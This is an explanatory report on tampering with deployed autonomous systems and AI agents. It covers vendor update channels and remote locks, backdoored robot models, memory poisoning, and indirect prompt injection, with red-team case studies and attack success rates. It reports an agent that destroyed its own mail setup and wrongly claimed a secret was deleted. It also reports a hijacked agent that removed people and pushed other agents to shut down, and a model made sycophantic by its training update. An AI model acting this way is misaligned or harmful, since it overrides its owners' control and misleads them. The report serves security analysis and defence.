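# Tampering with deployed autonomous AI systems, and who answers for it

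## What counts as tampering, and who can do it?

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, some drones and weapons, and software agents that send e-mail or pay invoices. Most of these systems keep changing after they enter service. The supplier sends new software, the organisation running the system adjusts its settings, and occasionally an unauthorised person gains access. An *intervention* is any act that changes a deployed system's behaviour or takes control of it. *Tampering* is an intervention without authorisation from the party entitled to make decisions about the system.

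The *vendor* supplies the system or the AI model inside it. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the deployed system, and is often its owner. An *insider* misuses access they have through work for the vendor or the operator. An *outsider* has no legitimate role in supplying or running the system.

### The parts that people can change

Suppose a warehouse uses a wheeled robot with a camera and an arm to pick boxes from shelves. The warehouse's order system sends it jobs, an AI model turns the jobs and camera images into movements, and the vendor keeps a link to the robot for support. Such robots have to stay connected. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) explains that machines that move goods around a site depend on fleet-management services, and that service robots fetch commands and updates from the cloud. These connections also expose the robots to outside manipulation.

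The model is a large set of numbers, called *weights*, that are set by training and determine how it responds. Someone who replaced the weights could make the robot drop every box with a particular mark but otherwise work normally. Researchers call behaviour like this, which is trained into the model and appears only in response to a chosen trigger, a backdoor. (The word can also mean hidden access to a system.) Evidence of such backdoors in robots still comes mostly from simulation. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists several for models that turn images and instructions into movements. Of these, researchers tested SilentDrift and Flow-Hijack only in simulation, and State Backdoor on a real robot as well.

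Changing weights takes skill and access to the training or release process, while changing settings may take only an administrator's login. Agents built on language models usually have a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. A robot also has ordinary settings, such as speed limits and no-go zones. Editing one line could let the robot drive at full speed in an aisle where people walk.

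The model may also have *tools*, which are programs and services it can use, and a *memory* that carries notes from one job to the next. A false note that the fire exit counts as storage space would have the robot stacking boxes there on every later shift. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that takes in complaints and reads a doctored attachment. The agent stores as a "learned fact" that refunds of a certain type need no review, then mishandles every later complaint of that type. Without memory, the attachment would have affected only one session. The same work argues that tools, memory and credentials multiply the ways to attack an agent rather than just adding to them. That seems right as a rough guide, since a misleading message can do much more damage when a program can make payments than when it can only answer questions. *SoK* (2026), a survey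 of attacks on AI agents, reports that agents frequently hold credentials for mail, payment and cloud services.

Unlike the other parts, inputs routinely come from strangers. A sign taped to a shelf could send the robot to the wrong bay even if nobody had touched its software. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) built such misleading signs and tested them on agents for drone landing, driving and aerial tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle.

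A robot can't simply ignore all writing, because it needs to heed some written warnings. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers told a robot arm running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to box a toy while a handwritten note in view warned of wet paint. The arm went ahead. It also refused a legitimate job when a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The researchers' filter got both cases right. Two demonstrations on an old model don't show how often such errors happen, but they do show that the two kinds of text are hard to separate, because the real warning and the stray text came in through the same camera.

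The model runs on top of ordinary software, such as the operating system and the motor controls. Altered motor controls could stop the robot from slowing down near people even while the model worked as before. The *update channel* is the connection and credentials used to deliver new software, models or settings to the robot. Anyone who controlled it could replace all three in a single update that the robot would accept as genuine.

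Finally, somebody could send the robot driving commands directly over its network connection. Mobile robots from the manufacturer MiR were once vulnerable to something close to this. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) records flaws, with identifiers from 2020, that left the message system linking the robots' internal programs open to anyone on the network, with no login required.

An attacker can also start with a device other than the robot. IT-Online's *Barcode scanners in cybersecurity threat to warehouse industry* (2026) describes an audit in which the security firm Kaspersky found no authentication between a widely used barcode scanner and its base station. Someone within radio range could send keystrokes to the attached computer, which would process them as if a worker had typed them. From that computer, the attacker may be able to reach other machines on the warehouse network.

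### Who can reach which part

Access to these parts is uneven. For a robot that works on the operator's site with support from its vendor, the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| Part | Vendor | Operator | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Trains, stores and replaces them | Usually none, unless it hosts the model itself | Vendor staff with training or release access | None |
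| System prompt and settings | Writes the defaults and may lock some | Sets the rules for its site | Staff with an administrator's login | None |
| Tools and memory | Supplies the connections | Chooses the tools; may read or clear the memory | Staff who maintain tools or records | Indirect, through material that the system stores |
| Sensor and text inputs | Little, day to day | Controls the site, its labels and its job orders | Floor staff and order clerks | Anyone who can put a sign or message before the system |
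| Ordinary software | Writes and releases it | Installs it, sometimes configures it | Developers and maintenance engineers | None |
| Update channel | Runs the servers and holds the keys | Accepts or delays updates, where the vendor allows it | Release engineers | None |
| Network connection | Remote support link | Runs the local network | Network administrators | Radio range, or the internet where the system faces it |

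The vendor's column often covers several companies. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent's model, tools, prompt templates and safety filters may come from different providers, each with its own update cycle. An operator may therefore depend on changes made by four companies while having a contract with only one of them.

"None" in the outsider's column means no normal access, but outsiders can still gain access through flaws. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed weaknesses (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and that only eight required touching the hardware. These are counts of known weaknesses that outsiders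 could exploit, and they provide very little evidence about actual attacks.

Vendors often use one update channel, with shared credentials, for every machine of a given type, so a fault that exposes the credentials on one machine can give an attacker access to the whole fleet. Yarbo gave all its garden robots the same administrator password, and the researcher Andreas Makris was able to take control of more than 11,000 of them, according to Information Age's *Hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world*.

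### When an intervention becomes tampering

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes tampering as "an intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that in February 2026 the engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained control of about 6,700 DJI robot vacuums while trying to build a remote-control app that used a games controller. He meant no intrusion, so his discovery may not count as tampering under NIST's wording. For accountability, it makes more sense to leave intent out, because the owner has lost control of the machine whatever the stranger intended.

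The European Union's Machinery Regulation instead requires machines to collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in their software. Recording both is sensible, because a machine can log a change to its software but cannot determine whether someone had the right to make it. People argue about that right, as three awkward cases show.

Suppose the warehouse robot's vendor finds a dangerous flaw and overnight sends a patch that also slows the robot down, which the operator would have refused. The vendor had the technical means and a decent reason. Whether it had the authority depends on the support contract, and perhaps on safety law that requires vendors to fix dangerous products whatever the customer prefers.

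Vendors give their customers different amounts of choice about security fixes. Universal Robots, which makes industrial robot arms, issued a patch for a critical flaw, but the patch has no effect until the customer installs it, as TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* points out. SharkNinja fixed a flaw in its robot vacuums on its own cloud servers, so owners had nothing to install and no chance to object. Yarbo pushed a security update to all its robots but let owners keep their machines offline without losing the warranty. Modern Robotics reports that, before SharkNinja's fix, someone with a digital certificate taken from one Shark vacuum could command others in the same cloud region. Where that is possible, an owner who declines a patch may also be putting other people's machines at risk, which is an argument for giving owners less choice.

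Suppose the operator replaces a worn camera with another maker's part and edits the software so that the robot accepts it, although the licence forbids such edits. The vendor will see an unauthorised change to software on which people's safety may depend, and the operator will reply that it owns the robot. The contract is the place to start, but a law protecting repair could make the clause unenforceable. A breach of contract alone also doesn't settle whether the edit is tampering, because the operator could lose its warranty and still be the party entitled to decide what happens to the robot.

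Sometimes a vendor has no need to forbid changes because its software undoes them. Information Age found that when owners of Yarbo robots changed the shared password, the next firmware update reset it. The robots also ran software that restored certain files after an owner deleted them. Yarbo describes this as protection against accidental damage, but concedes that mechanisms which make remote-access components hard to remove "can create trust concerns".

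The last case is a vendor that refuses to support a use it objects to, the kind of refusal at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Suppose the warehouse takes on a weapons manufacturer as a customer and the robot's model vendor disapproves. If the vendor declines to sign a contract, it has not intervened, because nothing already in service changes. If the model refused such jobs from delivery and the operator knew this, the refusal is part of what the operator bought. If the vendor alters the model or cuts off service afterwards, it is intervening, and the intervention is tampering if the operator had a right to that use and the vendor had reserved no right to stop it. A built-in refusal that the vendor did not disclose is harder to excuse, because the operator had no chance to agree to it.

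In all three cases, having technical access to a system does not settle whether someone has the authority to use it. Yarbo's remote access is the clearest real example, because the company and Spain's national cybersecurity agency described the same feature differently. Yarbo first told Makris that it had deliberately designed the feature to provide "timely and accurate solutions" to faults, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. The agency's entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), describes a hidden, undocumented backdoor that users cannot switch off in the settings and that survives a factory reset. Both descriptions could be accurate. A support feature becomes objectionable when owners do not know about it and cannot refuse it. Yarbo has since more or less accepted this, and plans to keep remote diagnosis but allow only authorised staff to use it, and only after the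 user agrees.

The European Union's rules require manufacturers to design control systems so that operators cannot change settings in ways that could create a hazard. The robot should block such a change even if the operator has the administrator's password and the vendor's written permission.

### Three questions about any intervention

Establishing accountability for an intervention means determining who could have made the change, who did make it, and who must answer for the harm.

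Governments have begun to treat this as a separate security problem. In 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents. According to TechInformed, accountability is one of the guidance's five areas of risk, alongside others such as excessive privileges and poor configuration. The guidance concentrates on groups of agents working together. In *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, the law firm Reed Smith explains that each agent in such a group has its own model, inputs, tools, permissions and memory. Somebody could have changed any of these, so there are many possible culprits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that an investigator has to trace causes across the handoffs from one agent to the next, which makes it harder still to find who made the change.

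Anyone who knew the shared password for Yarbo's robots could have changed one, including the company's own engineers and Makris. Because they would all have used the same password, a login is poor evidence of who connected. Yarbo says that its new system will give each robot separate credentials and record who connected, when, why and under which work order. Co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann wrote that he was "accountable for what shipped on our products". His statement is welcome, but it does not establish what the company would owe to someone injured by a hijacked mower.

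Whoever changed the system may well not be the one who must pay for the harm. If an outsider used an old flaw to drive a warehouse robot into a worker, the worker might never find that person, and might have a better claim against the vendor that shipped the flaw or the operator that left the patch uninstalled for months.

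## How can a vendor change or stop a system after delivery?

The vendor of a warehouse robot often has more power to change it than the operator who sees it every day. The vendor can send new software, read fault records, enforce a licence or close the customer's account. If the robot's AI model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can also replace the model without touching the robot.

The best evidence about physical machines comes from human-driven buses, trains and harvesters. It also applies to self-driving machines, because vendors maintain both through the same kinds of connection.

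### Updates and remote diagnostics

An *over-the-air update* is new software that reaches a machine through a mobile or internet connection. The vendor signs the software with a secret cryptographic key, and the machine downloads it, checks the signature and installs it, usually at the next restart. The signature shows that someone with the vendor's key released the software, but not that the software is harmless or that the owner agreed to it. An owner would normally notice a message, a restart and a new version number. After a silent update, the owner might notice only a change in behavior, such as a robot braking later than it did the week before.

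Remote diagnostics let the vendor's engineers read temperatures, battery levels and error codes without a visit. The owner is unlikely to notice this. But many diagnostic links also accept commands, so that engineers can reset a controller or correct a setting when they find a fault. After such a command, the owner might see an unexplained restart or a setting that nobody on site had changed.

In 2025 Ruter, the transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, tested how far such access extends on electric buses. It put a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch firm VDL inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong has direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. The control system for the battery and power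 supply can be reached over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card in the bus. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus can't receive updates remotely, so engineers have to plug in to change its software, according to ScandAsia.

Ruter found a possible way to shut down a bus remotely but did not report testing it. Thubron notes in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* that Ruter did not claim to have evidence of Yutong trying to control a bus. The cameras had no internet connection, so nobody could use them to spy remotely. According to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*, nobody could steer a bus remotely into a crash either.

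Some accounts draw stronger conclusions from the test than Ruter did. A commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS (2026) says Ruter concluded that the buses posed a national security risk, which is stronger than anything in Ruter's own summary. By contrast, electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) takes Ruter's remark that the bus's systems were "barely integrated" as a sign that nobody had hidden a backdoor there. Ruter concluded from this only that such a bus is easy to isolate. The absence of a hidden backdoor is also weak evidence about a vendor's intentions, since a vendor with open maintenance access doesn't need one.

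Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. Yutong also says the connected unit has no link to the brakes or steering, DonanımHaber's *İngiltere'de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* reports. That is compatible with Ruter's finding, because cutting the power can stop a bus without touching its brakes or steering. The claim that updates don't affect vehicle control is harder to reconcile with a connection that reaches the power system. Requiring approval helps only if the bus itself rejects unapproved software, and Ruter's summary doesn't establish whether it does.

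British officials also judged remote shutdown technically possible, but found no evidence that anyone had done it and planned no ban, DonanımHaber reports. In Denmark, the transport company Movia said the risk applies to any electric vehicle with online software, whoever made it. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* mentions a Danish review that found no documented security gap specific to Chinese buses. Movia still plans to tighten its security, according to Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*. The connection determines what a vendor can do, while the vendor's home country affects who might pressure it to act. Finland's security police say that China constantly seeks openings for cyber operations against Western countries, which testing a bus inside a mountain cannot confirm or refute.

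Operators can cut the connection immediately by removing the SIM card, Bus-News reports. Some Finnish bus companies have already disconnected their Yutongs. Johanna Wallin of the Helsinki transport authority told MTV Uutiset that these companies lose remote diagnostics and that disconnecting may affect warranty repairs. Ruter is trying to keep the benefits of the connection by adding firewalls and by delaying signals to the bus so that its staff can examine an update before it arrives.

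### Locks tied to a licence, a date or a place

A vendor can also program the software to stop the machine under set conditions. The machine might run only with a valid licence, until a certain date, or in certain places. Such a lock needs no connection to the vendor when it triggers, because a clock, a counter or a satellite positioning receiver is enough to set it off. The machine then won't start, and it may show the owner an error message that suggests an ordinary breakdown.

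Security researchers accuse the Polish manufacturer Newag of building locks like these into its Impuls passenger trains. In 2021 the regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie invited bids to overhaul eleven of them. According to the chronology in Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), Newag bid for the work and lost to SPS, an independent workshop. Seven months after signing the contract, SPS still couldn't get the trains running. It hired Dragon Sector, a group of researchers, to find out why.

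Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) summarises what they reported. One mechanism counted the days a train stood idle and immobilised it after too many. Another used satellite positioning to detect when a train was at an independent workshop and block it there. RAILTARGET describes a further function that would stop a train after a million kilometres, and reports that other railways came forward with similar experiences. The idle counter would have been especially effective against outside repairers, because trains stand idle during an overhaul and SPS's contract allowed 60 working days for each one.

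Newag denies ever building anything into its trains to cause failures or to keep competitors from servicing them. It argues that SPS lacked the competence for the job and never sought a licence for the control software, and that unauthorised changes to train controls endanger passengers. It also says that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business, but Newag had bid for this same job, which weakens that argument.

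Newag blames various faults on the researchers' interference. But by its own chronology, the railway and SPS were already asking for help in April 2022 with trains that wouldn't start, apparently before the researchers began. Newag also accepts that the researchers' work got the trains running. This suggests that software, rather than worn parts, was stopping the trains, but it doesn't establish who wrote the blocking code or why.

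404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reports that Newag demanded that operators withdraw the repaired trains from service. In its copyright claim, however, Newag states that the researchers installed no modified software. If that is right, the safety argument for withdrawing the trains is much weaker.

The dispute is still in the courts. In July 2024 Krechetov and Savenkova reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for damages over idle trains. By March 2026, according to Spider's Web, Newag was suing SPS and individual researchers in two cities. It sought more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for harm to its reputation. Neither court had ruled. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's practices,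 although Newag says the authority declined to open a case in 2022.

Much of the copyright case depends on who counts as a lawful user. In its 2021 *Top System* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag argues that neither the railway, the workshop nor the researchers lawfully held the control software. A court could accept that argument and find for Newag without deciding whether the locks existed. The reputation claim may come closer to that question, because the truth of the researchers' statements matters there.

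### Remote stops and closed accounts

Some vendors openly sell the ability to stop a machine. General Motors' OnStar service can prevent a stolen car from restarting, or slow it to idle speed while the brakes and steering keep working, according to OKdiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*. Slowing a car is much safer than cutting its power on a motorway, and a vendor of self-driving machines would likewise need to plan for a safe stop.

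The best-known use of such a lock comes from the war in Ukraine. In *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (2022), CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 machines from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. The thieves moved some of them to Chechnya, more than a thousand kilometres away, while the dealership tracked them by GPS. When the thieves tried to use the harvesters, they found them remotely locked. The report relied on an unnamed businessman. It is good evidence that such a lock exists, but it left unclear whether the manufacturer or the dealer sent the command.

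A vendor that can lock stolen harvesters, a use few people would object to, can also lock the machines of a farmer who falls out with it. Deere already had a reputation for restricting independent repair. Spider's Web reports that the company spent years blocking outside repairers and threatening them with US copyright law.

A vendor can also stop a machine by cutting off something it depends on, for example by cancelling its SIM card, switching off a server or closing the customer's account. If a warehouse robot gets every route from a cloud service, the operator will notice within seconds. If it needs the service only to renew a monthly licence, it could run normally for weeks and then fail to start.

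### Changing a hosted model

Many software agents use a model that runs on the vendor's servers. The customer's program sends a request with the model's name, and the vendor decides which weights produce the answer. A general name can point to one set of weights on Monday and another on Tuesday. The customer would see the same name and price but somewhat different answers, and would need repeated statistical tests to be confident that anything had changed. Some vendors also offer dated versions, which they promise not to change until they retire them.

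Editing the system prompt is even quicker, because it requires no training. An edit on the vendor's servers applies from the next conversation. A few lines can change behaviour a great deal, as an unauthorised edit to the prompt of xAI's Grok showed in 2025. The customer might notice a different tone or a new kind of refusal. Customers who build their own agents usually write their own system prompt, so this route mainly affects people who use the vendor's finished products.

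OpenAI used both methods within a few days in April 2025. On 25 April it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous model the next day, which took about 24 hours. The company said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

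OpenAI accidentally made its model a flatterer through a deliberate update, but Anthropic's trouble later that year involved no intended change to the model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced weeks of complaints about Anthropic's Claude models to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran them. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was an error in the software that selects each next word. Using a dated version of the model would not have protected customers, because the faults were in the systems running it and its weights had not changed.

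In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic attributed complaints about its programming tool to two deliberate changes and a bug. In March it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. Later that month it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which made the tool seem forgetful. In April it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, which made the tool worse at programming. Anthropic reversed both changes and fixed the bug, but users had complained for weeks before they got a full explanation.

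These episodes would have looked much alike to a customer, since in each case an agent that had worked the week before started making mistakes. But customers can reasonably demand different things depending on the cause. A vendor can give notice before it changes a default or a prompt. It can't give notice of a bug it hasn't found, but it can test for bugs and report them promptly. Customers also depend on the vendor to tell them which kind of change occurred. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders have no direct way to check that.

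### How hosting limits the vendor

The vendor's reach depends heavily on where the model runs. Apart from OpenAI's rollback, the times below are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | What the vendor can change | How quickly | What the owner would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by the vendor | Weights, the vendor's own system prompt, safety filters and access to the service | Minutes for a prompt edit or a closed account; about a day for OpenAI's rollback | Different answers under the same name, or refused requests |
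| Model on the customer's machines, with updates | Anything that an update contains; perhaps a licence that the software must renew online | Hours if updates install automatically; otherwise whenever the customer installs them | A new version number, altered files or a restart |
| Model on an isolated network | Nothing from outside; only what somebody carries in | At the next service visit or approved transfer, often weeks or months later | The visit or transfer itself |

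A customer that runs the model on its own machines can usually keep a copy of the old version and go back to it, while a customer of a hosted model depends on the vendor to keep the old version available. Because these arrangements differ so much, Anthropic's access to its deployed models became an issue in its court case against the Pentagon.

Isolation is the strongest of these protections, but it works only against changes from outside. The locks that researchers described in the Newag trains would work just as well on an isolated network, because the code was already on board and needed only a counter or the train's position to trigger it. An owner who isolates a system without examining its software still trusts whatever the vendor installed before delivery.

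### How much access should a vendor keep?

Vendor access can prevent a lot of harm. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger checks that drivers were paying attention while using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. It delivered the remedy over the air, whereas a recall that depends on workshop visits leaves many cars unrepaired for months. Because OpenAI hosts GPT-4o, it could release the bad version quickly and also restore the old one in a day. A vendor that hosts its model can also close the account of a customer who uses an agent for fraud, but it is unlikely to recover weights from a criminal's own computer.

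Fast updates deliver fixes quickly, but they also spread mistakes quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Even if a vendor never abuses its access, someone else can gain it. Experts working on the Ruter test found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform used by Yutong and other companies, which the provider has since fixed. A government could also order a vendor to stop machines abroad, and a vendor in a commercial dispute may be tempted to stop them without an order.

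These objections are much stronger against some powers than others. Offering a patch and stopping a machine are separate functions, and a vendor could keep the first while leaving the second to the operator. Ruter's plan to hold back and inspect updates is a step in that direction. But inspection leaves the old flaw in place for longer, and an operator without skilled staff may simply install patches late without inspecting them. Automatic updates are probably the better choice for a robot vacuum, but a city's buses are different. Roughly a quarter of Helsinki's buses are Yutongs, according to figures that Wallin's authority gave MTV Uutiset, and the city reportedly intends to use its buses to evacuate people in an emergency. A remote stop would do the most damage then, because nobody could wait for the vendor to reverse it.

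## How can an outsider take over a system through its inputs?

An outsider with no password and no signing key can still send an e-mail, publish a web page or tape a sign to a shelf. If an autonomous system reads the words, they may change what it does. When the target is a software agent, security specialists call this *agent hijacking*, or indirect prompt injection. NIST describes it as inserting malicious instructions into data that an AI agent may take in. The attacker doesn't touch the agent's software, so its weights, settings and version number stay the same throughout. (Malicious extensions and packages are a different route, because they do change the software.)

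### How text becomes a command

Suppose the warehouse also runs an agent that handles e-mail from suppliers. The operator tells it to read each message, match the invoice to an order and schedule the payment. When a message arrives, the program around the model joins the system prompt, the operator's request and the text of the message into one long sequence. The model then predicts the text that comes next, which may be a reply or a request to use a tool, such as the payment system. If it is a tool request, the program carries it out with the agent's credentials.

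A hijacker sends a message that contains an invoice and an instruction. If the model's output follows that instruction, the program pays the wrong account, using access that the operator deliberately gave the agent. The program can't easily catch this, because a request to use a tool looks the same whichever part of the text prompted it.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form on a website and a badly written site runs them. Programmers largely solved that problem by passing the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the contents can never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says no equivalent fix exists for language models. A model handles everything as tokens, which are words or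 pieces of words, and "there is only ever 'next token'". Further training can make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. He thinks the problem may never be fully solved. OpenAI said much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Patches still help with particular products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have leaked a company's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in 2025 and said no customers had been affected. The fix closed one way for data to get out, but Copilot still has to read e-mail from strangers.

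### What happened when researchers attacked live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an e-mail account and access to a chat server. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own operating instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

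In one case, a researcher e-mailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent that belonged to somebody else, and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, and when she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole mail setup on its machine. She approved, then approved again when it checked with her, and it went ahead. The agent lost access to its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website.

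The researcher wrote to Ash openly, so this wasn't indirect injection, but the underlying weakness is similar. Although Ash had been told who its owner was, it had no reliable way to avoid giving a stranger's requests the same authority as the owner's.

Another case was a true hijacking that lasted beyond a single conversation. A tester persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The tester could still edit the page, and later added harmful rules. When he reminded Ash to consult the page, it removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted. But other attacks failed. An agent rejected instructions that a tester had placed in encoded text, in an image and in fake system messages, including more than 14 variations on one approach.

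A case study like this can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate failure rates, and they did not record every failed attempt. Several testers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, so reporting only the success would make the agents look weaker than they were. The results also depend on the setup. An agent with a working delete button might have just deleted the message, and few companies would knowingly give a mail agent unrestricted control of its machine. The study also does not rank the two models, since testers did not try the same attacks on both.

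### How often hijacking succeeds

A better source for success rates is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote software or operated a screen. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply concealed this from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

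Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less. But the average includes clumsy attempts by beginners, so it may understate what a skilled attacker can do. When the researchers ran 2,679 attacks that had already worked at least once against every model, the success rate was 2.5% on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an openly released model from Alibaba. A serious attacker would start with proven attacks like these. Small variations on one template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that different developers' models share the weakness.

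Newer models do better in some tests, though the differences between models are very large. The February figures below come from VentureBeat's summary of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July figures, which Anthropic also published. The December figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

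| Model, 2026 | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted programming environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
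| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, December | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

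The risk of hijacking can depend as much on the task as on the model. Attackers never hijacked Opus 4.6 in the programming test, but they usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it operated a screen. A buyer who saw only the programming result would badly underestimate the risk of using the same model to browse the web.

Comparing vendors is harder than the table makes it look. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that the developers used different tests. According to Cross, OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness for GPT-6 Sol against indirect injection, but that figure can't be compared with a success rate over 15 attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is more useful for comparing vendors because one company runs the tests and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them.

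The Decoder notes that Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios were independent trials, it would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and new attacks may do better than those tested. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute found that the strongest attack already in its test suite worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while the strongest new one worked 81% of the time. Both the model and the attacks are now dated, but a low score against old attacks remains weak evidence of safety. Gray Swan has therefore kept repeating its competition, most recently in August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later bounty for hijacking complete agent products, which should give a better idea of the risk in actual use.

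### Why small rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can greatly change the success rate over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rate of strong attacks on that model as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independence would predict about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. In an extreme case where 5% of tasks always fell to an attack and the rest never did, a hundred attempts on the same randomly chosen task would have a 5% chance of success,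 the same as one attempt. However, an attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than independence would predict.

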